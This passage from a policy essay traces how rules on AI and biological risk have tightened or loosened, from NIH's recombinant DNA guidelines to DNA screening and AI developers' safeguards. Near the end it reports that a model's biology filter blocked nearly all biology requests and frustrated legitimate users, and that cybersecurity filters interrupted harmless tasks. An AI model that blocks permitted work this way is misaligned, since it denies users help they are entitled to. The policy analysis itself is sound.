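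The companies benefited from the program and lobbied for it, but it still ended. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a rule can end even when an industry depends on it. It also suggests that an industry's stake in a rule protects it best when the rule is permanent, because supporters can then keep it by blocking change.

### Who would gain from AI-bio rules

Several kinds of company could profit from rules meant to stop AI from helping anyone cause biological harm, but none depends on such rules as completely as Emergent's vaccine business depends on the government.

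| Group | What a binding rule could bring | What could limit the gain |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis firms that already screen orders | Competitors would have to pay for screening too | Stricter customer checks, delays and possible penalties |
| Suppliers of screening software | More customers | Nonprofits offer free tools |
| Firms that test AI models for biological risk | Paid work, if the rule requires outside tests | Developers or government agencies may do the tests themselves |
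| Large AI developers | One national standard, and costs that smaller rivals find harder to bear | Disclosure, delays, liability, and exemptions for small companies |

DNA synthesis firms have the most obvious interest. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, screen orders voluntarily. Screening costs money and can delay a sale, so a competitor that skips it can be cheaper and faster. Twist Bioscience, a large American member, has spoken in favour of requirements that bind every seller. Its position resembles that of the chemical companies that had already built their fences, except that Twist's competitors may be undermining the security its screening provides, because a dangerous customer only needs to find one seller who doesn't check.

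Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid supply screening software and would gain customers if screening were required. But two nonprofits, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offer their tools for free, which should keep prices down.

Outside testing of AI models is still a small business. Deloitte, for example, has worked on biological risk tests for Anthropic, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, runs its own tests. Testers don't yet appear to have much political power. An early version of California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

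AI developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A month later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for federal protection from state AI laws, partly because it disliked a patchwork of rules, as chemical companies had. In April 2026 OpenAI supported, and Anthropic opposed, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and had not acted recklessly.

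Sacks's accusation has the same problem as those against Emergent. Anthropic may gain from SB 53, since it already published much of what the law requires. But it endorsed the bill only days before the final vote, after the bill had been moving through the legislature for months, and there is little sign that the bill would have failed without its support. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small competitors out.

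Some companies have an interest in looser rules. Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. These campaigns concern AI regulation in general, and biology is only part of the argument.

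A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check its claims about the danger, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Twist would gain if every seller had to screen orders, and screening might also stop an attack. Judging the rule still requires estimating how many dangerous orders it would stop and what it would cost everyone else. Opponents who would save money under weaker rules also have an interest, so their claims need checking too, but their savings don't show that stricter rules are useless.

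## Biosafety committees and the loosening of the recombinant DNA rules

An American university scientist who buys synthetic DNA from a company such as Twist may also need the university biosafety committee's permission to use it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a university to have such a committee if it funds this kind of work there. The committees date from the 1970s, when some scientists feared that an accident with the new technique of recombining DNA might start an epidemic. The assessed risk soon fell, and NIH loosened most of its rules within about five years. The case closely resembles the security rules discussed so far, but these rules were meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

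### What a committee does and what it risks

A biosafety committee mainly decides whether an experiment has enough containment, based on the organism, the laboratory and the researcher's training. Containment levels run from biosafety level 1, an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions, to level 4, for the most dangerous pathogens. Under the NIH guidelines, the lowest-risk experiments are exempt, some need only a notice to the committee, and others need its approval before they start. A few also need approval from NIH. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that most committees also oversee other dangerous biological research, such as the storage of deadly pathogens, although NIH policy does not require it.

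The two members from outside the institution are supposed to represent the local community, but they are often scientists or biosafety experts, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022).

If a committee approves too much, NIH can suspend or end the institution's funding, but the penalty is usually milder. NIH found that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. NIH told Undark that it doesn't audit committees, so a lax one can go unnoticed for years.

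A committee that approves too little delays its colleagues' work, and its members can suffer for it. When Zach Adelman chaired the Virginia Tech committee, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their safety plans weren't good enough. He was seeking tenure at the time, which depended on the approval of senior colleagues.

### Five years of loosening

In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions. The guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The NIH guidelines banned some experiments and specified containment for the rest.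 For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

A year later, in June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Talbot, an NIH official, gives this account in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used the strain, so the experts' conclusion in effect lowered the assessed risk of most of the field.

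The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, recorded how the rules changed, as did Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

| Date | Change | Share of experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines | All permitted experiments needed local and federal review before they started |
| December 1978 | Lower containment; the lowest-risk classes exempt | Most no longer needed federal review before they started |
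| January 1980 | Less containment and federal paperwork for *E. coli* K-12 | About 80 percent |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review where the guidelines specified containment | About 97 percent; about 85 percent could use the lowest containment |
| July 1981 | Most work with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other organisms exempt | Up to about 80 percent for K-12 alone |

These percentages describe relief from different requirements. An experiment that no longer needed federal review might still have needed a local committee's approval, though by 1981 fewer than 15 percent did. The best single measure of the whole change is in a footnote in GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), which reports that by then only about a sixth of the research that the 1976 guidelines covered still needed a committee's review and approval.

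The July 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the biosafety committees, who were asking to give up a large part of their own work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that committees cling to precautions.

### Why NIH could loosen the rules

The rules were easier to change because they were not laws, but that alone was not enough. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But they had no procedure for revision, and he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had to hold hearings, answer objections and get the revision past lawyers in its parent department.

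The 1978 revision solved this problem by creating a routine for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published it for comment, and its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public and voted. NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months. Officials did not need a crisis or a new political campaign to make each change, and a panel of outsiders shared responsibility for the decision.

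NIH also made the revision easier to defend by giving the public a larger role. It expanded the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health, and required two outside members on each local committee. TSA later did something similar when it relaxed its rule on scissors and added new searches.

Congress could have made the rules much harder to loosen. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, by Talbot's count, and some would have required laboratories to have licences or stopped the research completely. Scientific leaders paid little attention until NIH invited them in and read them some of the proposed penalties. They and their organisations then lobbied against the bills, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

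The scientists were well organised, bore most of the burden of the rules, and could see what research they were losing. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American guidelines prohibited it. The theory that committees are too cautious assumes that nobody can identify research lost to a precaution, which is untrue when foreign competitors are doing the forbidden experiment.

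NIH also paid for experiments that could lower or raise the estimated risk. In the best-known experiment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. If the fears were right, some of the mice should have caught the virus. Opponents sued to stop the study, but a federal court let it go ahead in March 1978. The mice that received the live bacteria did not become infected. The results came out in 1979, too late for the first major revision of the rules but in time for the larger relaxations of 1980 and 1981. One virus couldn't settle the question for every experiment, but polyoma was a demanding test because very little of it is needed to infect a mouse.

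No laboratory can run a similar experiment on whether terrorists have lost interest in a weapon, which is probably the main reason to doubt that security rules would loosen as smoothly, even with the same kind of advisory committee. The scientists who lowered the estimate of recombinant DNA's risks also stood to gain from doing so, so loosening the rules could have been a mistake that favoured them, but experience since then suggests it was not. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard, and NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* shows that the *E. coli* K-12 exemption was still in the guidelines decades later.

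### What stayed

The committees survived an attempt to make them optional. In April 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee asked a working group to study the proposal, and the group disagreed with it. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

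There were good reasons to keep the committees, although their survival could also be a small ratchet, since the danger that created them had largely disappeared. NIH spent only about $500,000 running the guidelines in fiscal year 1980 and had six people working on them full time, although committee members and researchers also gave their time. Reviewers sometimes caught problems, as when an applicant did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin and an adviser who knew the species pointed it out. Abolishing the guidelines might also have led states and cities to write their own, which worried scientists as it later worried chemical companies.

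Federal review of individual experiments continued to shrink. In 2019 NIH stopped reviewing gene therapy trials, which the Food and Drug Administration also reviewed, but local committees still had to approve them.

### Evidence that committees are too cautious

If biosafety committees demand more than the evidence justifies, we would expect many to have kept strict local rules after NIH relaxed the national ones. GAO asked about this in its 1987 survey, which 261 committee chairs answered.

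| Answer from committee chairs | Public institutions | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted stricter research guidelines than NIH required | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Raised containment above what NIH required | 19 percent | 36 percent |
| Spent too much effort on review for the risk involved | 10 percent | 11 percent |
| Thought that research needing review was at least somewhat likely to escape the committee | 35 percent | 26 percent |

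About a quarter of the committees had adopted stricter rules. GAO did not ask whether these rules were left over from 1976 or suited to unusual local hazards, so at most about a quarter had kept outdated rules.

The companies were stricter than the universities, even though most of them followed the guidelines voluntarily. This contradicts the theory's prediction that the institutions most dependent on outside funding will be the most cautious. Fear of lawsuits is a better explanation than fear of losing grants. The Office of Technology Assessment expected courts to use the guidelines as the standard of care in negligence suits against companies. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because only about half of the companies doing such research had registered a committee, and those may have been the most careful.

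### Evidence that committees are too lax

The fullest evidence on how committees behave suggests the opposite. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group, asked 390 committees for their meeting minutes, which NIH required them to provide. Some had no minutes. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007) reports that Utah State University's committee approved at least 48 projects before it ever met. Rockefeller University's committee met once in 2003, for the first time since 1998.

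Hammond repeated the request in 2006 and analysed the results with Margaret Race, an ecologist. They chose 100 institutions that had laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher and searched the minutes for reviews of federally funded projects that appeared to need that level. They could confirm a review of every such project at only two institutions, but they found no grants for such projects at 32 of the 100. Of the other 68, they confirmed every review at 3 percent and none at 40 percent.

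A review missing from the minutes may still have taken place, and Hammond was campaigning for tougher oversight. But poor records can't explain why the University of Wisconsin's committee approved work with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at level 3 when the guidelines required level 4.

Race and Hammond published their analysis in 2008. In a talk that February, announced in CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), Race argued that the system needed to be improved or replaced immediately. Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many held quick reviews without the full committee, which NIH did not allow, and in 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure relevant experiments reached the committee.

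Some committees have improved. In 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes. The replies took nearly two months or longer, but four institutions, including Rockefeller, sent minutes and an invitation to a meeting. Undark's reporters watched three committees discuss safety in detail, including one that debated whether a study belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2.

Many newer committees also have a commercial reason to work quickly. By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 committees for clinics and biotechnology firms, and one of them, Advarra, aimed to finish each review within six business days. A company that often rejected proposals could lose customers, although Advarra told Undark that its pay does not depend on the decision.

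Some committees may still be too cautious despite these findings. A committee may approve most projects with little scrutiny and still demand pointless precautions for a few. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, which reports a national survey, describes "vast differences" between committees and attributes them to differences between institutions. But many committees hardly met, which does not fit a general bias toward caution.

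### Delay and over-compliance

Biosafety review sometimes slows research. In Boston, a separate city committee must approve all work at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Kate Mellouk, who managed research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that delays sometimes frustrated scientists and that the local rules didn't necessarily make anyone safer. The city replied that its inspections gave residents assurance that federal oversight could not provide. The dispute concerns an additional layer of review, so it offers little evidence about ordinary committees.

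The best examples of over-compliance come from laws with criminal penalties. The Patriot Act of 2001 restricted who could possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a 2002 law required laboratories that held them to register and submit staff to background checks. *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List Regulations* (2010), by Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, describes how some laboratories destroyed their cultures or gave them away rather than meet these requirements. Iowa State University destroyed its collection of anthrax strains in October 2001, with the FBI's agreement, before either law had passed.

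A laboratory that rarely used its old frozen cultures had little reason to pay for registration and risk prosecution to keep them. When cultures were discarded, most of the loss fell on other researchers, who might have needed the strains later. Relaxing the laws could not bring those strains back, so counting only how long the laws stayed in force would miss this lasting damage.

Dias and colleagues (2010) found that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola, and the number of authors writing them, grew after 2002. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding as before. The new rules may have caused some of that increase, but funding had also risen sharply, and the extra money may have gone to new buildings or less productive projects.

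Laboratories and university managers could make these decisions without a biosafety committee. The decisions show that institutions can overreact when a mistake could lead to prosecution, but they are weak evidence about biosafety committees, where the worst penalty for a mistake is normally the loss of a grant.

Ethics boards, which review research on human subjects, provide better data on excessive caution. Green and colleagues (2006) sent the same low-risk study to boards at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The median wait for approval was 286 days. Sending one experiment to dozens of biosafety committees would be a good test, but nobody seems to have done it.

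The comparison with ethics boards has limits. Ethics boards often argue about the wording of consent forms and how much risk a volunteer may accept, and neither question has a standard answer. Biosafety committees usually start from a published classification of organisms and a recommended containment level, so they have less discretion. Ethics boards also enforce federal regulations, while the NIH guidelines are a condition of funding. An escaped pathogen can harm people who had no part in the experiment, whereas an unsafe trial mainly harms people who agreed to take part.

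### NIH's changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 1 June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the approved minutes of new biosafety committee meetings online, as CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* explains. Researchers no longer have to write to hundreds of committees to find out whether they meet. They could also compare the containment each committee chose with the NIH minimum to see directly how often committees require more.

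In September 2025 NIH announced a review of its whole biosafety system (NIH, 2025), and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* describes the aim as covering all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research." Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH planned to issue a final policy in the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026).

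The draft would tighten some rules and loosen others, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Committees would have to review work with natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. But a single member could approve certain low-risk experiments alone, and the current rules forbid such approvals. Many committees did quick reviews in the 2000s, so this change would partly legalise an old practice. Committees could also lower containment for moderately dangerous organisms without asking NIH, and genetically modified plants would no longer need review.

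The draft is also a small test of the theory about compliance industries. It would require committee approval for fewer clinical trials, keeping the requirement mainly for products that can spread, replicate or integrate into a patient's DNA, or that need riskier handling, so the companies that run committees for hire could lose business. If NIH keeps the change despite their objections, their financial interest was not enough to preserve the old rule.

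Greater openness could make institutions more cautious. The draft would require them to post every incident report online, including minor ones that they no longer had to send to NIH. The public could read about a researcher being bitten, while a six-month delay might appear only as a line in the minutes. Some institutions might add precautions, and some staff might stop reporting small accidents.

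Vague rules can have a similar effect, because an institution that can't tell whether a rule covers an experiment may decide to avoid the experiment. In August 2026 a separate federal policy on risky pathogen research drew criticism even from some scientists who wanted tighter regulation, because they feared its wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

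### AI-designed biology

NIH does not require biosafety committees to review AI models. The current guidelines cover work with genetic material, and the 2026 draft covers laboratory research with pathogens, modified organisms, toxins and similar materials. Neither covers models that design proteins or viruses, or genetic sequences on a computer. A 2024 federal policy on dangerous research encouraged but did not require institutions to watch for computer models that could help design more dangerous pathogens. A committee could choose to review such models, though its members might not know how to judge them.

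Biosafety committees review AI-assisted experiments under the same rules as any other experiment, once someone proposes to carry them out. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported making working viruses from genomes designed by an AI model. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The model's developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data as a precaution, and NIH rules did not require any biosafety committee to check that decision.

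Committees usually judge a new organism or toxin by its natural relatives, so they may find AI-designed ones harder to classify. The draft policy would let a single committee member approve work with toxin proteins that are not on the federal list of the most dangerous toxins. A newly designed toxin might be missing from the list only because nobody had made it before.

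## How AI-bio rules have moved so far

NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules after experts lowered their estimate of the risk. Nothing comparable has happened with AI and biology. Since 2023, developers and governments have mostly raised their threat assessments, but they have both tightened and loosened their rules. This short history shows what besides a lower threat assessment leads them to loosen a rule, but not how they would respond to one.

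### What novices can do with an AI model

Most assessments concern uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available help, such as internet search. Uplift is only part of the threat, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can obtain the materials.

Written tests suggest that uplift is large. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices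 using them.

AI help had a much smaller effect in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the companies' safety filters.

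Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to succeed. At the 6.6 percent they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

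Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

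The trial's results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large uplift, but a real attacker's experience could differ in either direction. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

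Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected AI to help more than it did in the trial, predicting success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the trial's result and each other's answers. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

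### What later models changed

By the time the trial's results appeared in February 2026, companies had released stronger models. Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

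In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the first threshold but not the second. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported the same conclusion about both thresholds "with some uncertainty." Between these two judgments, Anthropic revised its definition of the second threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so they may not be fully comparable.

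In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it.

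Some models get a lower rating because they are less capable. For example, Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited. That judgement applies to only one model, and anyone with access to a stronger one can use it instead.

Governments have not described the danger as falling either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best ones outscored PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. US intelligence agencies warned in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic quotes, that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats." The assessment focused mainly on states that probably have weapons programs, so it provides little evidence about novices.

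Developers write most of the detailed assessments, and they have conflicting incentives. A high rating advertises a model's power, but it also obliges the company to block requests from paying customers. The assessed threat has probably risen, because Anthropic's ratings, the independent tests and the government reports all point to an increase. The Active Site trial is the main evidence that part of the threat was lower than many experts had feared, but it tested models that are now more than a year old.

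### The rules and who can lift them

| Rule | What triggers it | Who can lift it | Expiry or review | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Computing power used in training, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The president | No expiry date | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| DNA screening as a condition of federal funding | A federally funded buyer orders synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it | The White House | Review at least every four years | Framework April 2024; order to revise it May 2025; stricter policy November 2026 |
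| Export-control order on two Anthropic models | A decision by the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | None known | Imposed 12 June 2026; lifted 1 July |
| Anthropic's biology safeguards | Anthropic's own assessment of a model | Anthropic | No expiry date | Tightened May 2025 and June 2026; narrowed August 2026 |
| OpenAI's "High" classification for biology | OpenAI's own assessment of a model | OpenAI | No expiry date | First applied July 2025 |
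| California's SB 53 | Computing power; the heaviest duties also depend on revenue | The legislature | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | The legislature | No expiry date | Softened before it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Computing power, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission for a single model; EU legislators for the law | A developer can ask for reassessment | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
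| Federal bills on DNA screening | Sales of synthetic DNA, including to private buyers | Congress, if they become law | The bills die if this Congress does not pass them | Pending in December 2026 |

None of these rules ends automatically on a set date, which separates them from the surveillance powers and the chemical program.

### Two federal orders that ended quickly

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had said the order hindered innovation. On 23 January, Trump signed a new order meant to secure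 American dominance in AI.

The revocation came from politics and competition rather than a lower estimate of the biological threat, which the new administration still treated as serious. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening of synthetic DNA, which AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the plan highlights as a critical safeguard. The order had lasted less than 15 months, which shows how easily a change of party can undo an executive rule.

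The export-control order lasted even less time. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a notice of the return. It is unclear how much biology figured in the order or why the department lifted it. Anthropic's assessment of the threat from the models was no lower after the order than before, so this is poor evidence that rules loosen when a threat falls.

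Anthropic's own safeguards remained after the order ended. Some users thought Fable 5 had become less capable while it was unavailable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that outside testers found the model unchanged, but with a filter that sent the hardest tasks to an older model.

### DNA screening

Nucleic acid screening began with companies looking for ways to prevent misuse after scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount this history and describe the American policies that followed as a series of reactive steps.

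In April 2024 the White House issued a DNA synthesis screening framework under Biden's AI order. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) described it as a way to encourage DNA suppliers to screen orders. But ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers had to buy from suppliers who screen as a condition of federal life sciences funding. Suppliers, however, mostly vouched for their own screening.

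The framework stayed settled for only a few months after the order that created it ended. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months. The new order was meant to make enforcement stricter, but at first it left universities and suppliers unsure which rules would apply. A count based only on the order's wording would show a tightening, even though the requirements researchers faced in 2025 may have loosened.

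The framework's replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), compares the two. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through approved screening, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The framework relied on self-attestation, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards and test the screeners, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

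A researcher who commits a violation can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Penalties like these led some laboratories to destroy their pathogen collections after 2001. That reaction seems less likely here because a researcher can comply just by changing supplier.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science, reports that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so fast. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

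A related federal policy also became stricter. On 28 July 2026 the White House restricted two categories of high-risk biological research, replacing earlier oversight built around a list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The new policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

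### The bills in Congress

A future president could revise the screening policy as easily as Trump revised Biden's. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" that would discourage suppliers from investing in screening. The group wanted Congress to put the requirement into law, along with a process for updating the details without new legislation.

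Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in December 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier of synthetic DNA, with binding rules that the Commerce Department would review every two years. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would require all companies selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen their orders. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening.

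In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum to shared national security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents. She also warns of congressional gridlock and regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. A statute would protect screening from a hostile president, but it would be harder to loosen if screening later proved unnecessary. The reviews that NTI and ARI propose would reduce this problem only if reviewers could relax requirements as well as add them.

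### Company safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of filters and security measures, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, and called the step a "precautionary and provisional action." Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security requirements so they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. That change made the standard easier to meet and did not result from a lower assessment of the biological threat.

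OpenAI told reporters in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach "High" in biology, according to Fortune (2025). The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks online, as the first to reach that level. OpenAI also said this was a precaution, as it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies tightened their safeguards before any attack, which none of the theories about scares and crises would predict.

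In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its general policy by dropping a promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe in time. It explained that competitors had made no such promise and governments had not stepped in. Competition and politics caused this loosening, which came while the company's estimates of its models' abilities were rising.

The restrictions on biology questions tightened a few months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that blocked nearly all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a more precise filter that blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Users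 could again ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Better technology caused this loosening. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give an attacker "significant uplift." The company had rewritten the instructions that define a dangerous request, consulted experts and retrained the filter. It says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no figure for how many get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security. As with the new airport scanners, the case for loosening the restrictions depends on the test results.

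Anthropic has also relaxed its safeguards through trusted access. Life scientists can apply through a verification program to use Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions. As of November 2026, the company had recently expanded this program. OpenAI announced a similar program for vetted researchers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Like PreCheck, these programs loosen the rules only for approved people. Because they rely on better information about the user, they can do this even if the assessed threat hasn't changed.

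Comparing two versions of one model also makes a safeguard's burden easier to measure. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a programming test because its cybersecurity filters interrupted harmless tasks. The same comparison on ordinary biology work would give the company one of the numbers it needs to decide whether a filter is still worthwhile.

### California, New York and the European Union

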